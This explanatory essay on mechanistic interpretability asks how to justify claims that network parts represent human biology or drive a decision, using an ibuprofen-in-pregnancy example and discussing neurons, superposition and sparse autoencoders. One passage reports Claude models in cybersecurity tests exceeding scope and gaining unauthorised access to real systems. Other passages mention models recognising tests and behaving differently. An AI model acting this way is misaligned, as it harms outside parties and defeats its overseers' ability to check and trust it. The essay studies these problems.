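# Saying which parts of a neural network represent human biology and what its decisions take into account

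## The two statements and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts by training on text until the network predicts the next word well. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. The developer designs the training but does not write the rules that the finished network follows, and seldom knows what they are. *Interpretability* is the field of research that aims to discover these rules. Its mechanistic branch examines and alters the computation inside the network, while other methods only compare inputs with outputs.

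People who want to trust such a system would like to make two kinds of claim about its insides. Claim A has the form "these components represent human biology", where a component is any identifiable part of the network, such as a single unit or a block of its numbers. Claim B has the form "the decision process takes X into account". Each combines several smaller claims, and people easily mistake evidence for one of these for evidence for all of them.

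### A question about ibuprofen

A woman who is 32 weeks pregnant asks a model whether she may take ibuprofen, and the model correctly advises against it. Ibuprofen is an NSAID, a type of painkiller that blocks the body's production of prostaglandins. From about 20 weeks the fetal kidneys produce most of the amniotic fluid, and the US drug regulator, the FDA (2020), warned that NSAIDs can impair those kidneys and so reduce the fluid. From around 30 weeks the drugs can also cause the ductus arteriosus, a connecting blood vessel at the fetal heart, to close too early. The UK regulator, the MHRA, uses 28 weeks as its cutoff. Its notice, *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* (2023), reports a cohort study in which low amniotic fluid occurred in 3.8% of pregnancies with exposure in the second or third trimester, compared with 2.5% with exposure in the first.

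Claim A about this exchange is that particular components contain the model's knowledge of the fetal kidney and circulation. Claim B is about what influenced the model's answer. The harm to the fetus may have counted against a yes. Training may have instilled a general legal caution, which would produce a warning about almost any drug in pregnancy. The woman may have phrased her question as if she expected a no, and models tend to give people the answer they seem to want. Several of these influences may have operated at once, and we can't tell from the text of the answer how much each contributed.

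A language model can contain a fact without using it in its answer. For Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers collected 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered without error. When they added a sentence in which the user announced a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Turning down one internal quantity associated with refusal brought it back to 93%. The researchers presented this as preliminary work, but the recovery suggests that the model still contained the information needed for most of the questions and that something else determined its answers, which even a perfect map of where it stores facts would not have explained.

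### What the statements would be good for

One use is predicting the model's other answers. If harm to the fetus drove the ibuprofen answer and the model's knowledge is accurate, it should readily suggest paracetamol, the best painkiller in pregnancy according to the NHS's *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking or using ibuprofen*. It should also make an exception, as the FDA does, for the low-dose aspirin that doctors prescribe for certain pregnancy conditions. A model driven by legal caution would hedge about both drugs, and one inclined to please people would give way once the woman added that she took ibuprofen throughout her last pregnancy and was sure it was fine.

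Anyone can test these variations by typing them in, but that doesn't show what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on a robust method and the other on a brittle shortcut. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, so they can't establish that a model has lost dangerous biological knowledge. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers helps, though perhaps less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

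After something goes wrong, people want claim B about one particular action. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on trials in which it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet and set it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

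If a model represented its targets as part of the exercise, the remedy is a better-sealed test. The model itself has to change if it represented the targets as real and this made no difference to what it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company made this type B claim while its detailed analysis was still under way. Lindsey, whose team has since moved towards near-term safety work of this kind, writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context drove its decision.

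The most ambitious use is to check what a system aims at and, if necessary, change it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition and editing their internal mechanisms among the field's goals. Some safety proposals go further and would redirect a system's internal search towards a chosen goal, which assumes that someone can find the search. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers can locate a mechanism, confirm its causal role, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably.

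### From token to answer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that gives a list of numbers for it, often several thousand long. That list is the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers at each word position. The network then works through its layers, often dozens of them, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, a layer turns the incoming stream h into

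h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Each step is an addition, so the stream at any depth equals the original token's numbers plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers rely heavily on this property because it lets them split a result into contributions from separate components.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head uses its own fixed tables to compute three lists for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it multiplies the query at t with the key at each position it can draw on, divides by the square root of the lists' length, and converts the results into shares that add up to one:

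share of position s = softmax over s of (query at t · key at s) / √d.

The head then mixes the values in those shares, applies one more multiplication, and adds the result to the stream at t. In the ibuprofen case, a head at the end of the question might give most of its share to "32 weeks pregnant" and so copy information about the stage of pregnancy to the position where the answer begins.

The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) half of a layer consists of *neurons* and works on each position separately. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, to produce a single number called its activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,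 Part 2*).

Suppose one number in the stream measures "late pregnancy" and is 0.9, and another measures "NSAID" and is 0.8. A neuron that adds the two and subtracts 1.2 gets 0.5, so it writes its fixed list multiplied by 0.5, which might push towards words about kidneys and warnings. With the pregnancy alone the result would be −0.3, and with the drug alone −0.4. The neuron would write nothing in either case, so it computes an "and". Many current models use a more elaborate neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons of this kind, which multiply two weighted sums after one of them has gone through a smoother cut-off.

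After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a fixed list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token an *output score*, and the scores determine the probabilities from which the model draws the next token. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for "avoid" is a sum to which every head and every neuron contributes directly. Earlier components also affect the score indirectly by changing what later ones write to the stream, so the sum alone doesn't show their full effect.

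The model appends the chosen token and runs again, once for every token of its reply. "The decision" to advise against ibuprofen may therefore have formed before the first word or over a sentence or two. This makes the decision harder to trace as well as to define. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced one specific token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

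### Weights, activations and meaning

The *weights* are the tables, the neurons' fixed lists and the multipliers in their sums. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same for every user and question. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes from the weights and one particular input. In the toy example, the 0.5 is an activation, and the rule "add the two and subtract 1.2" is made of weights.

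Interpretability researchers have mostly worked on activations. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, associates activations with the question "What is the AI thinking?" and weights with the harder question of why it thinks that. An observer who sees a neuron activate at 0.5 on the woman's question learns something about that moment. Whether the neuron would also respond to naproxen, or to ibuprofen at 12 weeks, depends on its input weights and on everything earlier in the network that affects it.

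This difference affects both claims. Knowledge of the fetal kidney must be in the weights, since it persists between conversations, but researchers mostly see it in the activations when a prompt elicits it. Claim B is about a single answer, but "took the harm into account" implies that the answer would have been different, or at least less firm, without the harm. A record of a single run cannot establish that, so researchers have to change something and run the model again, or work out from the weights what would have happened.

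A developer can print out every weight and every activation exactly and still not know what they mean. The toy neuron was easy to understand only because the example supplied names for its inputs. The engineers of IBM's chess program Deep Blue could say what each of its numbers stood for, but nobody has named anything in a trained network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from 2023, says that the mathematics of the network is known exactly, but not why it yields the behaviour. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* compares this to explaining a car's differential with quantum fields, which would be correct but would leave out the gears.

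Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the kind of addition used on a clock face. They could inspect every number in the model from the start, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, they understood only in retrospect that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. In large models, single neurons and single attention heads are also unreliable guides, because they often respond to several things that seem unrelated. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons.

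Labels and experiments can close part of the gap. In 2024 the research lab Transluce examined why the small model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The lab had already recorded which texts most strongly excited each place in the network where an activation appears, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. Some of the strongest activations were in places associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. This nearly completes claim B for one answer. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* praises the demonstration but adds that knowing something related to the meaning of millions of such places is different from knowing everything about the meaning of one.

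### The chain of evidence

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. For claims A and B, it helps to divide the work more finely, into five links, because a test can settle one point without settling the next. Claim B needs all five links, and claim A needs all but the one about the decision.

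- *Choice of parts.* Someone has to specify which components the claim is about, and why the network should be divided in that way and not another.
- *Information.* The activity of those components has to vary with the biology itself, here the condition of the fetal kidney and circulation, and not merely with words like "pregnant" that tend to accompany it.
- *Use.* Altering the components while the model runs has to alter how it handles biological questions, since a network can carry information that no later step draws on.
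- *Role in the decision.* The alteration has to move this particular answer in the direction and by roughly the amount claimed, so that removing the represented harm to the fetus makes the model readier to say yes.
- *Completeness.* Whoever makes the claim has to estimate how much of the biology, or of the decision, lies outside the named parts, because one confirmed pathway leaves open how many others lead to the same advice.

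## Which parts to name: neurons, directions, learned features and weights

Testing Claim A requires first choosing which parts of the network to name. A transformer's design already divides it into parts such as layers, attention heads and neurons, but the model's knowledge of kidneys need not fit neatly into any of them. Researchers have mainly tried single neurons, directions in the space of activations, features that a second network learns to pick out, and pieces of the weights. Much of the field turned from neurons to learned features around 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued for going back to neurons.

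### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons are the obvious place to start, because the model's own arithmetic splits along them. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the output of an MLP, leaving out constants, as a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(h · kᵢ).

Here kᵢ is the neuron's list of input weights, σ the non-linear step, aᵢ the activation and vᵢ the fixed list that the neuron writes to the stream. The dot stands for the weighted sum. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons have a special status inside the MLP, which Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating all its coordinates and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged. This makes a single neuron a reasonable candidate for a part and a single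 number in the stream a poor one.

*Polysemanticity*, in which a single neuron responds to unrelated things, put researchers off studying single neurons. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models looked even worse. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

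Given figures like these, claim A could hardly have been about neurons. If one neuron responded to kidneys, legal citations and Korean text, saying that it represents human biology would describe only about a third of what it responds to, and switching it off would also impair how the network handles legal citations and Korean text.

### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation was that the model's concepts correspond to directions, and that these seldom line up with neurons. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each concept has its own list of numbers, or vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors of whatever concepts are present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, put this as

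h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example using vectors of two numbers. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5), and each number in the sum depends on both concepts. Most methods also let a concept be present to different degrees, and measure its strength by taking the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction.

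A list of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Superposition would get around this limit by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. An extreme case fits three concepts into two numbers. Let "kidney" be (1, 0), "heart" (−0.5, 0.87) and "lung" (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. If only "kidney" is present, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along each of the other two gives −0.5. A neuron that replaces negative values with zero would discard those negative values. But if "kidney" and "heart" are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and measuring along either of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. This packing therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together. The first of the two numbers also changes with all three concepts, so anyone studying it alone would find it polysemantic.

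Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, but polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons would also be polysemantic if every concept had a direction at right angles to the rest but those directions didn't line up with the neurons. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for all the concepts. Extracting readable directions doesn't prove superposition either, because the extraction methods can find such directions where there is no superposition.

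The formula has another weakness, which matters for a subject like biology. Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same sum. In the same way "NSAIDs block prostaglandin production" would be indistinguishable from a sentence in which prostaglandins blocked the production of NSAIDs. McCoy and colleagues therefore test a richer formula in which each word's vector f is first combined with a vector r for its role in the sentence, such as subject or object:

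h = W (Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ stands for a table of all the products between the two lists, and W and b reshape the result. Researchers found structure of this kind in all seven language models they examined. By editing one model's activations, they also made it behave as if "clever" had described the lawyer in a sentence instead of the doctor. Zhang and McCoy fitted such a formula to simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in activations in each of the three language models they tried. Both studies used short, regular inputs, unlike much of the text in a textbook. Still, they suggest that a complete list of concept directions would leave out some of the biology a model represents, namely what acts on what.

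### Sparse autoencoders

Even if concepts do have directions, the model comes with no list of them. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small second network that a researcher trains on many activations from one place in the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from them:

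z = σ(W_in h + b), and ĥ = W_out z.

Each column of W_out is one feature's direction. The list z is several times longer than h, so there is room for many more features than dimensions, but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero by minimising

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The second adds up the strengths of the features in use, and the multiplier λ sets how much that sum counts. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, since otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features. Barez and colleagues report typical values of k between 32 and 150.

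The result is a dictionary of directions and, for every token, a short list of the active ones and their strengths. These features come without labels, so researchers, or more often another language model, read the texts on which each feature is most active and write a label, which then needs testing. Barez and colleagues credit the method with recovering millions of features, many much closer to a single meaning than neurons had seemed to be. Some also changed the model's behaviour when researchers altered them.

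But the loss depends only on the activations, not on what the model does with them, so it can be lower when one feature merges two concepts. Suppose the first of an activation's two numbers measures "NSAID" and the second "late pregnancy", and the ibuprofen question produces (1, 1). One dictionary has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rebuilds the activation with both at strength 1. Another has a single feature along (1, 1), which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one, and rebuilds the activation with a strength of 1.41. Neither makes any error. The penalty is 2λ for the pair and 1.41λ for the single feature, so the single feature has the lower loss. TopK would also count it as one feature instead of two.

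Whether that reading is right depends on the rest of the model. If some later neurons trigger a warning about stomach bleeding for any NSAID, and others use the stage of pregnancy to work out a due date, the model uses the two features separately and the combined feature is an artefact. If the only later neuron that uses them is the "and" neuron from the earlier example, which adds them together, the combined direction is a sensible unit. The activation is (1, 1) in both cases, so the activation alone isn't enough to tell them apart. A model could also contain all of these neurons. Each of the three directions would then matter to some part of the model, even though no dictionary needs all three to rebuild the activation.

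In a dictionary with room for all three directions, the sparsest solution when both concepts are present uses the combined feature and leaves the one for "NSAID" at zero. An auditor who watched only the "NSAID" feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the drug on the question where it mattered. Barez and colleagues describe a real case of this *feature absorption*, in which a feature for words starting with S stayed off for "short" because a separate feature for that word represented its first letter instead.

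### Different dictionaries for the same model

If a dictionary listed the features that a model really uses, training the dictionary again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features turned up under different seeds. Differences between seeds appeared in several layers of three language models. SAEs that used the penalty on strengths were more consistent across seeds than the newer TopK type, even at equal sparsity.

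The missing 70% may be less of a problem for naming learned features as parts than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each feature how likely a similar one was to appear in a new training run. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, but groups of them covered the same small region of the activation space in each run. For a broad concept such as pregnancy, a single feature may therefore be a reproducible part, while for something as rare in ordinary text as the ductus arteriosus, it would be safer to name a region spanned by several features.

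The size of the dictionary also changes the answer. A larger SAE often splits a smaller one's features. For example, one feature for "bank" may become separate features for river banks and investment banks. This can be an improvement, but the new features sometimes respond only to particular words. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) asked whether a dictionary of some size is complete and has entries that can't be divided further. The first test moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so its dictionary had been missing information. Others could replace features it already had. The second test trained another SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary, and found that features of large SAEs often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A larger dictionary therefore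 adds some new information and some combinations of simpler features, and there's no obvious size at which to stop.

A stricter check applies the method to a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on trained transformers with SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated scores of how well the features could be explained did not distinguish the two. A random network still receives a different list of numbers for every token, so its activations differ between a text about kidneys and one about tax. A feature that responds to the word "kidney" could therefore come from the input alone, and a good label on it would not be evidence that the model has learned what kidneys do.

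Measures of the computation distinguish trained networks from random ones better than readable labels do. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how much each feature in an MLP's output changes when each feature in its input changes slightly. In trained networks, most of these dependencies were close to zero, so each output feature depended on few input features. This was always much less true of random networks. The difference also appeared with standard SAEs, though it was smaller. So the features do capture something learned in training, but a readable label is not evidence of it.

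SAE reconstructions have also left out a good deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Methods have improved since 2024, but anyone claiming that certain features contain a body of knowledge still has to account for what the reconstruction missed. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. They also describe attempts to remove the ambiguity by retraining a model together with its dictionary while keeping the directions at right angles. Each activation can then be decomposed in only one way, but the retraining has changed the model that people wanted to understand.

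### Pieces of the weights

Much of the trouble with (1, 1) comes from looking only at activations. The neurons that would distinguish one reading from the other are in the weights, which suggests dividing those directly. Methods for *weight decomposition* write a network's weights as a sum,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ,

and look for pieces that add up to the original weights, of which the model needs only a few on any given input, and each of which is as simple as possible. A piece of this kind is something the network does, such as detecting an NSAID late in pregnancy and producing a warning. In the example above, separate pieces for stomach bleeding and due dates would show that the model uses the two numbers separately, and a piece that combined them would show up as well.

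This approach is attractive for claim A because the network's lasting knowledge must be in its weights. But the analyst still has to decide what counts as simple and how many pieces count as few, and a decomposition that reproduces the network perfectly on one set of texts may divide it differently on another. Researchers first tried such methods on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and listing the pieces that hold knowledge of human biology in a large language model would be much harder.

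### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons have one clear advantage over features in a learned dictionary, because neurons exist before anyone analyzes the network. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they used neurons to trace how models reach their answers. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October, arguing that the field had misread the evidence for superposition.

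Much of the early interpretability work studied InceptionV1, an image model with hardly any easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. The proposed explanation is that the old architecture had trouble learning in its deep layers. Neurons remained interpretable in versions spanning a 300-fold range in size. A small version had one neuron for cars, and a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated concepts together because they lacked room, the small versions should have been harder to interpret.

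Cammarata also revisits the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. In the new interpretation, no later neuron uses that combination, so the network had not stored the car feature there for later use. Cammarata attributes apparent polysemanticity mostly to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role extends to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might call the phrase and the letters unrelated.

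The essay gives figures for language models from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The more elaborate neurons of current models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate *pole*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says results were similar for models with trillions of parameters.

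According to the essay, these percentages depend heavily on how one counts. A neuron whose two poles each have one job still does two things. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation raters include. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one rater might count as the same job and another might not. In smaller samples that considered strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata describes the whole essay as a working hypothesis and treats the single score as a rough guide, which seems appropriate.

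*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that for the image model AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata attributes much of the messiness of neurons to old designs, so both findings could be correct. If they are, researchers need to check in each model whether the neurons are readable.

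### How much of a neuron the evidence covers

The essay's technical companion, the November paper by Tigges and colleagues, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the MLPs are alternatives called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd.

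To decide what a neuron does, researchers traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output. They grouped the occasions on which these connections were similar into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one with much larger effects than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method is better than judging by topic alone, because two texts that look unrelated may require the same computation.

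AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Removing a neuron does damage, and the second model's token-by-token simulation of the neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the damage that such a simulation could undo. But random text is an easy comparison. A description like "fetal kidney development" would be enough to tell the neuron's passages from football reports, but this wouldn't show whether the neuron also fires on kidney stones.

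The neglected weak activations may also matter. The 2.9% rise is an average over a large body of text, and rare facts contribute little to it, so a model could lose the reason why NSAIDs become riskier at 20 weeks of pregnancy and still perform almost as well overall.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined the sparsity figure more closely. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and had left alone an additional expert that processes every token. Counting that one, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all of the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. The study then applied this limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the models without experts, larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons on each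 token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rose.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

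Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a clear description, a person couldn't read the whole list for a single word of the model's answer. The study also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It had not yet repeated that check on the model from Goodfire's paper, where routing depends less on the token, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

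The neuron results may also depend on the texts used to test them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most useful in unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing the neuron results on nonsense text, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts meant to trick it into misbehaving. The last test matters most for dangerous biological knowledge, because a neuron that seems to represent "kidney disease" in encyclopedia articles could behave differently on malicious prompts.

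### What neurons add to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, describes neurons by what they do when they fire rather than by what makes them fire. The study reads each neuron's fixed output list with the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an internal state tends to make the model say, now or later. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, which include prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output shows a single job, because it contributes "John" in both cases. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

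By this standard, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times, for instance one through each of its two poles. The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers an older worry that each layer might have its own code, which would make it impossible to compare a "kidney" neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20.

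Shone and Dunlap then tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They used a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons, based on the passages that made each neuron fire most, its automated description and its Jacobian lens readout. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output list to the stream steered the model about as strongly as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours that further training had hidden in a model, and helped show how methods for deleting hazardous knowledge fall short.

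These results support choosing neurons as the parts more strongly than a high readability score does, because they show that the labels are good enough to act on. However, a tool can be practical without being complete. Steering a model towards talk of kidneys requires only one neuron that promotes such talk, regardless of how many others do the same.

### Readable neurons and the facts of biology

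If Cammarata's figures held for every language model, the candidate parts for Claim A would not depend on anyone's random seed or dictionary size, and the analyst would only have to choose thresholds and labels. Someone could go through the descriptions and pick out every neuron related to human biology.

A single picked neuron would still not contain a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. For the ibuprofen answer, one would expect neurons for NSAIDs, pregnancy, kidneys, fluid and warnings. But a model that had wrongly learned that NSAIDs increase amniotic fluid might well use neurons with the same labels. The labels name the concepts in the fact, and the two models would differ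 in how strongly those neurons drive each other and the output.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, show how a network can store facts without giving any of them a place of its own. They compute the weights of a fact-storing MLP from a formula, without training. The MLP works as a Hebbian memory, which stores each pair of associated items by adding a small pattern to a table shared by all the pairs. Each fact is therefore spread across many numbers that also hold traces of other facts. The number of weights needed to store F facts this way grows like F log F, which is the best possible rate, and earlier studies found that real language models come close to it. That doesn't prove that trained models store facts in this way. If they do, we can't cleanly pick out the particular weights that hold the fetal kidney, even though the same researchers can edit individual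 facts in their constructed networks without retraining.

Claim A can still hold if it is about a set of neurons and specifies how much each contributes. Even then, there is no clear cutoff for which neurons belong in the set, and the set leaves out the attention heads, which none of the neuron studies tried to label. A neuron that adds "kidney" to the stream may be equally useful in the question about ibuprofen and in a recipe for steak and kidney pie. Only tests on both kinds of text can show how much of what it does concerns biology.

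## Testing whether a part carries information about human biology

A neuron that fires on both a letter from a kidney clinic and a recipe for steak and kidney pie might represent an organ, a food or just a word. Deciding which requires a definition of "represents". Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, and by that definition almost any part that reacts to medical text would represent human biology. Claim A needs a stricter definition to help explain a model's answers.

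Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes one from the philosophy of cognitive science. Harding divides a network at some layer, so that the earlier layers turn each input into activations and the later layers turn those activations into an output. The activations that a task produces at that layer represent a property of the inputs if they meet three criteria:

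- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
- *Use.* The network uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation.* The activations on a particular input can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

### Being wrong about a kidney

The third criterion helps explain failures. Harding imagines the language model BERT rejecting the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might say that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if some internal state can stand for "verb" even when the word is a noun.

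A component that supposedly represents poor kidney function in a fetus must meet the same standard. Suppose a case note describes a woman at 32 weeks who has taken ibuprofen for a week and whose amniotic fluid has fallen. If the component stays inactive and later layers process the case as if the fetus were healthy, the component was wrong, and its error helps explain the model's bad advice. But if an analyst had defined the component's meaning as "whatever makes it fire", its inactivity could never count as an error, and Claim A would not explain any failures.

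When the component fires on the pie recipe, it may wrongly represent a patient's kidneys, or it may correctly represent something broader, such as kidneys of any kind. Harding counts a state as incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. By that standard, firing on the recipe would be a mistake if it pushed the model towards advice about kidney disease. If it only helped the model continue the recipe, the label "kidney function" was too narrow. So even a component's meaning depends partly on how later layers use it, and finding that out requires causal tests.

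Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A person's map of Toronto explains how they get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. If we could only say that they represent Toronto "for the trip to the Eaton Centre", the map would explain very little. Yetman therefore asks whether a state supports robust behaviour related to the property in general, meaning behaviour that persists when circumstances change slightly.

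This matters for claim A, which is about human biology, not one exam. A component that carries information about kidneys in multiple-choice questions should also do so in a patient's email and a translated leaflet. Harding has a practical reason for the restriction, since any experiment has to use a particular set of inputs. The two views are compatible if researchers test one task at a time and widen the claim only as results accumulate.

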